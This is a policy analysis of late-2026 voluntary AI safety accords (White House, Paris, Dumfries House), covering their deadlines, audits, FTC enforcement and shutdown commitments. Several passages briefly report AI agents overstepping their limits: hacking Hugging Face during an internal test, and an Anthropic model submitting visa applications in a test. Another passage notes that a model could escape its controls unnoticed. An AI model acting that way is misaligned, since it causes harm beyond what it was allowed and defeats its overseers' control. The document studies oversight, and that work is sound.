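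The internal controls are probably the least novel part of the accord, since every signatory had already published a framework describing some of its own controls. The clause on hacking is more specific than most of what the frameworks contain, but after a summer of break-ins the companies had strong reasons to address hacking anyway.

Setting up the internal checking team may require more change from developers. Many already have safety teams, as Crowell & Moring observed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), but a team that builds the controls is badly placed to judge them. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and gave seven of them zero for internal audit, though some of those companies may have had auditors they didn't mention.

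An outside audit of their controls would be new for at least some signatories. CAISI mostly tests models, for example by measuring how well one can find software flaws, while the accord's auditor is supposed to test the company's controls. The two kinds of test can give different results, because a model that is very good at hacking may be well contained while a weaker one escapes unnoticed. METR had already tested some of Anthropic's controls, but no comparable outside review of Nvidia or xAI is publicly known, so following the accord would be a bigger change for them.

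The accord only asks a company to "designate" a board committee, which could be an existing one, so this provision could change very little. OpenAI has had an independent board committee on safety, with the power to delay a release, since 2024. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, so they must already have independent audit committees. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so its committee would presumably come from SpaceX's board. Even so, a written warning from an auditor puts some pressure on directors, because shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, although they rarely win.

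The signatories with the least to change acted first. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised before the accord to admit embedded evaluators, and both announced arrangements by mid-November.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no supervisor when the companies signed it, but Trump said he would name one. On 4 October he announced a task force led by four officials, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. According to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026), the task force's first action was to tell AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, after a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. The accord had not mentioned reporting incidents to the government.

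The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December its members met representatives of all six signatories, and the White House announced dates for parts of the accord.

| Deadline | What the companies promised | Strength of the wording | Could an outsider check it? |
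|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed" | Only if the company or auditor discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | "Agreed" | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | "Committed" | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" | Only if the company discloses the meeting |

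The original accord had no firm deadlines, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). A company that promised to hire an auditor without giving a date could say in October that it was still looking, and say the same two years later, without breaking its promise. With a deadline, a journalist can ask all six companies on 1 January who their auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. In the earlier arithmetic, a deadline raises the chance of detection without changing the penalty.

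The promise about the board committee is weaker. CNA quoted the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the end of January. A company whose committee did not meet until March would have missed the target but could still say it had tried.

The deadlines also leave out the most important step, which is putting the controls into operation. By 31 December the companies must announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls", according to the White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Each company will apparently choose its own date for having the controls working. The statement mentions cybersecurity and biosecurity, but the full list of "critical areas" the controls must cover was still unsettled,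 according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. A developer could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on the last day of the year, with no audit planned until summer. Folha de Pernambuco's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reports that the companies acknowledged the industry needs standards for auditing such controls and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. This could make the audits more comparable, but it also lets the companies help write the standards they will be audited against. Coordination also carries some legal risk. Crowell & Moring reported that plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits over the companies'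 alleged coordination to slow AI development.

Anthropic and OpenAI could plausibly claim to have met the auditor deadline before it was set, so the other four companies will be a better test of its effect. Reports of the December meeting name no auditor for Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI. If several of them announce auditors in the last days of December, the deadline will probably have affected at least the timing, much as the Seoul deadline did for safety frameworks.

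Microsoft and Amazon offer a rough comparison, since both develop large models and neither signed the accord. If they appoint auditors on a schedule similar to the signatories', another cause is more likely. For example, Illinois law now requires safety audits, so large developers may need auditors whether or not they signed the accord.

### Enforcement through the FTC

The accord contains no penalties, but a company that breaks it could still face a legal case. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and a company can deceive people with a voluntary promise as well as with an advertisement. The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. To win, it generally has to establish that:

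1. the company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead
2. consumers acting reasonably would have been misled
3. the claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also presumes that explicit claims are material, which would help in an AI case because few people could say whether an audit affected their choice of chatbot.

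The text refers to building "trust with customers and the public", which makes it harder for a developer to argue that it made the promise to the president and not to consumers. Zuckerberg's post about public confidence would also help the FTC.

A more serious obstacle is that the accord mostly concerns the future. A company that sincerely plans to hire an auditor but doesn't has broken a promise, but its original statement wasn't necessarily deceptive. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a company that kept advertising a safeguard it didn't have. For example, a developer would be making a false statement about the present if its website said in January that an independent auditor checks its safety controls when it had hired nobody. The December deadlines therefore help the FTC indirectly by pushing companies to replace promises with claims about what they have done. A company's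 stated aim to hold a board meeting would be almost useless as evidence unless the FTC could show that the company never intended to try.

Even a successful case might cost the company little. For a first deceptive claim, the FTC can usually order a company to stop but can't fine it. In 2021 the Supreme Court also removed the commission's main way to recover money for consumers directly through the courts. The FTC can seek fines if the company later violates the order. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it paid a $5 billion penalty for violating that settlement. A developer that can gain a few months' lead over its rivals by skipping an audit might be willing to risk a first order.

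An FTC order can be more useful for what it requires a company to do. Facebook's 2012 order required outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. A similar order could make a developer's voluntary audits compulsory. But Facebook's experience with audits is discouraging. PricewaterhouseCoopers judged the company's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, during which Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data.

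The FTC had already been investigating AI companies for weeks when they signed the accord, according to Axios. The investigation became public the next day (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also planned to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

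The commission can also act against unfair practices that cause consumers substantial harm, regardless of what the company promised, and it has used this power against businesses with poor data security. The investigation could therefore lead to a case that doesn't involve the accord. The published accounts give no indication that the FTC is checking compliance with the four layers.

Ferguson's two jobs complicate enforcement. He chairs the FTC and helps lead the task force that set the December deadlines, so a case over the accord would draw attention to the failure of a policy he helps run. He has, however, suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests hack someone. State attorneys general have fewer reasons to protect the accord, and many state consumer laws allow fines for a first violation. On 14 October, eight of them sued OpenAI, alleging violations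 of consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

### Self-policing before an election

Trump signed the accord five weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. The Associated Press reported that the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and that data centres had provoked opposition from voters of both parties. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump presented the accord as self-policing and that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that had no bearing on safety.

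All this fits the view that the accord was mainly for voters. It gave them some reassurance while Trump continued to resist new rules, and it required almost nothing of the government. Crowell & Moring contrasted it with the June order, under which the government would examine models. The accord leaves that to companies and the auditors they choose.

The December meeting is harder to explain this way. Democrats had swept the elections a month earlier, so the deadlines came too late to win Republicans any seats. A government that wanted only a signing ceremony could have let the accord fade. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

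Officials and companies also used the same statement to tell the public that recent discoveries by AI companies, which had raised doubts about common forms of encryption, posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Setting dates was easy, and officials would show more commitment if they published a list in February of which companies had met them, since the list might embarrass both the companies and the White House.

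Outside experts disagreed about the accord's value. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Shri Narayanan, a professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

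Pascal's point about the race is the strongest objection, because the accord doesn't improve a careful company's position against a careless one. It calls on companies to find and fix problems but doesn't call on them to wait.

The accord's best chance of changing what developers do is through legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress, includes internal risk management and independent evaluation, which resemble parts of the accord. Companies could cite the accord as proof that Congress needn't act, but six of the largest developers have now called these controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". They would find it awkward to tell Congress that the same audits are too burdensome to require.

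## The Call for Control, the Paris Declaration and the Dumfries House Principles

Developers made the White House Accord with the government best placed to regulate them. Other governments have less power over frontier developers, most of which are American or Chinese. In late 2026 some of these governments tried to influence developers through two declarations. Only political leaders signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, while governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration. A third text, the Dumfries House Principles, came from a British charity after a meeting that King Charles had called, and several of the largest developers backed it.

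### What the leaders asked for in September

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay on pacing. Støre told the newspaper VG that they were responding to concerns raised by representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), so the influence ran at least partly from developers to governments. Anthropic had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, so the Call can't have prompted that promise.

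The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with evaluators given "sufficient access to assess risks".
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
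3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The leaders' first request was that companies make testing mandatory for themselves. A company can drop such a rule whenever it revises its policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can inspect nuclear sites because states have accepted binding agreements to admit its inspectors. An AI agency would need similar access to companies, most of them in the United States and China, and neither country's leader signed. The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight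 of AI*). Hindustan Times pointed out that the thresholds are also undefined.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call and repeated its request for an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). But he was about to leave office, so his successor will decide how hard to push for it.

News reports gave different numbers of signatories. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. There are more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen leads the European Commission rather than a country. France was not on the launch list, although President Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN that week. Other leaders could still endorse the Call after its launch.

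### Who signed in Paris

Macron brought together about 50 politicians, company executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. Their declaration cites the Call, the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork. According to ABC Color, the French presidency claimed that the declaration was the first to combine company commitments in support of a coordinated international response. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments of 2024. It is newer for heads of government and chief executives to sign the same detailed text.

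The published lists of signatories differ. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister's office named six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The Dutch government's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine governments and nine companies.

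| | On both lists | Only on the Canadian list | Only on the Dutch list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | None | Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia | Sakana AI | None |
| Civil society | None | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI | None |

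Canada's office said the list would be updated, so the three extra governments may have joined within hours. But the nine governments on the Dutch list are the same nine whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, so an official could have confused attending with signing. Global News also counted Japan among the first endorsers, which makes Japan's signature likely. The evidence for Britain and Sierra Leone is weaker. If Britain did sign, it did so less than two years after refusing to sign a different text in Paris.

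Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is missing from the Dutch list. This is probably a clerical error, since a late addition can't explain it. The Dutch list has no section for civil society.

The United States and China did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting. Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Amazon are on neither Paris list, and no Chinese developer is on either. The EU, which has the most extensive binding rules for frontier models, had no official representative on the attendance list. Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call appear on either list, and Germany, Australia and Singapore are among the missing.

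Several of the companies that signed are not frontier developers. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. For the most capable general-purpose models, the signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter most.

### The Paris commitments, clause by clause

The declaration creates no legal duties, but some of its verbs express promises and others only opinions. A company that "commits" to do something has made a promise it can break, while one that "recognizes" or "acknowledges" something has only agreed that it is true or important.

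| Subject | Who is supposed to act | Main wording | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | All signatories | "are committed to establishing" | No deadline |
| Publishing evaluation findings and creating a public repository | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Covers only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Following safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
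| Liability for large-scale damage | Policymakers | "recognize the need" | No promise to pass a law |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | No deadline or required level of detail |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | "commit to […] support" | Only where "appropriate", and in line with existing practices |
| Means to shut models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | Only for operations the developer controls |
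| Removal of safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | No action promised |
| Internal governance | Developers | "recognize the importance"; "committed to working on" | No finished structure promised |
| Incident alerts | All signatories | "are committed to"; "recognize the value" | No deadline or definition of a serious incident |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Policymakers | "commit to offer" | No deadline |

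The promise on disclosure is firm, but it adds little to what the largest signatories were already doing or had promised to do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere had promised in 2023 to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations, and Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments already reported capabilities.

The independent evaluation clause is the weakest of the developers' promises. Developers commit to support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives an outside evaluator four days with each new model can keep its promise by continuing to give four days. A developer that gives evaluators no access could argue that this is its existing practice. The second qualifier lets each company treat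 its current conduct as the standard, so the commitment lacks what Downs and colleagues call depth.

Developers promise to have "fail-safe mechanisms" that can restrict, pause or shut down a model, but they do not promise to use them in any particular situation. BetaKit described the commitment more broadly, as one to shut down systems when things go awry. The clause covers training and internal use, which is an advance on promises that apply only to released products. Internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test.

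A developer can't use a shutdown mechanism in time if it doesn't know that anything is wrong, and OpenAI did not link that attack to its agents until a week after it had ended. The promise also doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, which matters for Mistral because it publishes the weights of many of its models. Developers only "acknowledge" the related danger of abliteration, a technique for altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

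The public repository could be more useful. Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that people can compare them. This would reduce a problem with the Hiroshima reports, which were hard to compare because each company answered in its own way. The repository "could" include red-teaming protocols and the results of stress tests. But no one is named to run it or to decide which findings are sensitive, so a developer could publish the tests its model passed and classify the others as sensitive.

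On incidents, the signatories first say they are "committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning, but in the detailed paragraph they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". OpenAI could report another breach as slowly as it reported the Medicare one without clearly breaking this commitment.

The clearest new promise is that governments will offer confidential channels where employees and others can report systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". Anyone can check whether a government has opened such a channel. Protecting the people who use it is harder. Most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, which did not sign, so a signatory such as Norway can receive their warnings but can't stop their employers from dismissing them.

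Governments were more cautious about liability. In the text they only "recognize the need" to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, although ABC Color reported that policymakers had committed to doing so. The same sentence of the text includes legal certainty for AI companies among its aims, alongside protection for people who are harmed.

The sentence on safety standards has the most potential. In it, all signatories commit to ensure "strict compliance" with rigorous standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with independent evaluation. The commitment requires nothing where an authority has no such standards, but an authority can recognise a voluntary standard without passing a law. If Japan's AI safety institute and its British counterpart endorsed the same test for dangerous cyber abilities, they could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to follow it and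 cite the companies' own commitment. The companies could reply that neither institute is the competent authority for an American developer, since the text doesn't specify which country's standards apply to whom.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles met AI executives and others in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises conferences on international affairs, then ran confidential discussions and launched ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The principles are meant to set out values and limits for judging choices about AI, and "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

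The principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and cover what its developers and users owe to everyone else:

- AI should serve people and the environment, and respect human dignity.
- It should be "safe, honest and transparent by design".
- Humans should always remain in control of it.
- People should be accountable for important decisions.
- Developers should be prudent at the frontier.
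- AI should create opportunities in education and for fulfilling work.
- People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.

No developer is likely to announce that it disagrees with any of these. "Prudence at the frontier" could mean delaying a dangerous model or merely thinking carefully before releasing it. A developer that did either could claim to have been prudent, so almost nothing would count as a clear breach.

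Accounts of the companies' role also vary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports only that representatives of four developers were "on hand" when Ditchley published the text. LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding, but Mynet's *İngiltere Kralı 3. Charles bu sözlerle duyurdu!* describes them as voluntary and nonbinding, which fits their stated aim. None of the launch coverage describes a deadline, a monitor or a duty to report.

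Some people at the launch saw this gap. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers had to turn the principles into practice. For him, this means deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitoring the system as it changes, and being ready to intervene when something goes wrong. These steps are closer than the principles to instructions that a company could follow or ignore.

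The table shows which of the large developers backed each text.

| Developer | White House Accord | Paris Declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Named as a signatory |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Named as a signatory |
| Google | Signed | Absent | Named as a signatory |
| Nvidia | Signed | Absent | Named as a signatory |
| Microsoft | Absent | Signed | Named as a signatory |
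| Meta | Signed | Absent | Not named |
| xAI | Signed | Absent | Not named |

Google and Nvidia backed the Dumfries principles less than a month after the Paris meeting. The principles required less of them than the Paris text did, which may partly explain their support. But the two companies don't avoid all detailed promises, since both had also signed the White House Accord, which is more specific than the Paris text on audits and internal controls. The American government can investigate these companies, buy from them and block their exports, so they have more reason to please it than to please Canada or Norway.

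### The criticism in Canada and the case for signing

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris text but thought nobody would follow it up. He argued that voluntary commitments without "teeth" and regulators would fail, as earlier ones had. He suggested that anyone wondering how well voluntary standards work should ask the families in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where a mass shooting took place in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier because of violent content, but had not alerted the police.

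It is uncertain whether a warning would have prevented the shooting, but the case shows what happens when a company decides for itself which dangers to report. The Paris text leaves that decision to companies.

Critics can also point to the Canadian government's own conduct. Karadeglija reported that AI minister Evan Solomon, when asked whether Canada was leading on international AI safety, pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots. He also mentioned a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's research on safer AI. This is a sunk cost, so it is better evidence of the government's interest in safety than a signature. But shortly before the Paris meeting, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere. Canada would therefore be judging the conduct of a company it has a large financial interest in.

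Campaigners wanted governments to go further. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the September calls for coordination but asked every country to license AI systems, make companies and executives liable for harm, and shut out developers that fail basic safety requirements. Countries could take the last measure without American consent. The leaders behind the Call govern large markets, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain, and a developer shut out of all of them would lose a lot of revenue. The leaders did not threaten exclusion in the Call, so developers lost nothing by ignoring it.

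The case for these texts is that small states have little leverage over developers when they act alone. A developer may give up the Norwegian market rather than run a safety test designed only for Norway. If nine governments accept the same test, the developer has to run it only once and loses much more by refusing. Governments must agree on what to test and how to report the results before any of them can write a shared test into law or a procurement contract. They can use a declaration to start that work without waiting for a treaty.

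Some governments can also offer developers technical expertise. After the Paris meeting, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, pointed to the skills of the Japanese institute but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British institute's experience suggests that technical skill can persuade developers to grant access even when a summit text does not.

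Smaller states can also help define responsible conduct. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that Britain is not leading the world in AI the way the United States or China is, "but we are a voice". A definition matters if someone later uses it, as critics did with the White House commitments. Parts of the Paris text are detailed enough to be used this way, especially on shutdown mechanisms during training, but the Dumfries principles are mostly too general.

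Martin-Bariteau is right that somebody has to follow up, but it doesn't always have to be a regulator. OECD staff have collected Hiroshima reports for two years without legal power over the companies. The Paris signatories could give a similar job to the international network of government AI institutes, which they name in their text as a forum for technical cooperation. They have not yet assigned anyone to ask companies what they did, and Libnanews noted that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions.

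### What could first show an effect

By early December, the Paris Declaration was less than a month old and the Dumfries principles were days old. OpenAI signed its agreements with outside evaluators a week after the Paris meeting, but it and Anthropic had both promised in September to give outside evaluators access. The declaration may have given both companies another reason to continue, but it can't be why they began.

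The next serious incident could be the first test of the Paris text. If OpenAI or Anthropic tells an affected government within a day or two of discovering a breach, that would be a clear improvement on the Medicare case. But state laws with reporting deadlines could also explain a fast report to an American authority. A fast report to Canada or the Netherlands would be better evidence that the Paris text had an effect, because the state laws don't require one.

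OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google and Meta did not, so researchers could use the repository to check whether OpenAI and Anthropic publish results that they previously withheld and that Google and Meta still withhold. OpenAI and Anthropic scored well on transparency before they signed, so the results would have to go beyond what they already put in their model reports. Publishing a standardised set of test results would be a marked change for Mistral, which by June 2026 still had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

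Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before the model's release in September, so its next comparable model will be another test of the declaration. If Anthropic lets the institute test that model, the declaration could be one reason, along with the possibility of a British law on testing. If it refuses again, it may still be able to defend the refusal as consistent with existing arrangements.

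Governments can act sooner on their own promises. They can open a confidential channel for whistleblowers without agreement from the US government or any developer, so a signatory that has not done so by the end of 2027 will have little excuse.

Burnham wants world leaders to approve a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press. The United States and China, which stayed out of the Call and the Paris Declaration, both belong to the G20, so he needs their support. Before then, the Paris signatories have a year to agree on a common test and try it on the companies that signed. If they succeed, Burnham can bring the summit a working standard instead of another list of principles, along with results from at least two frontier developers.
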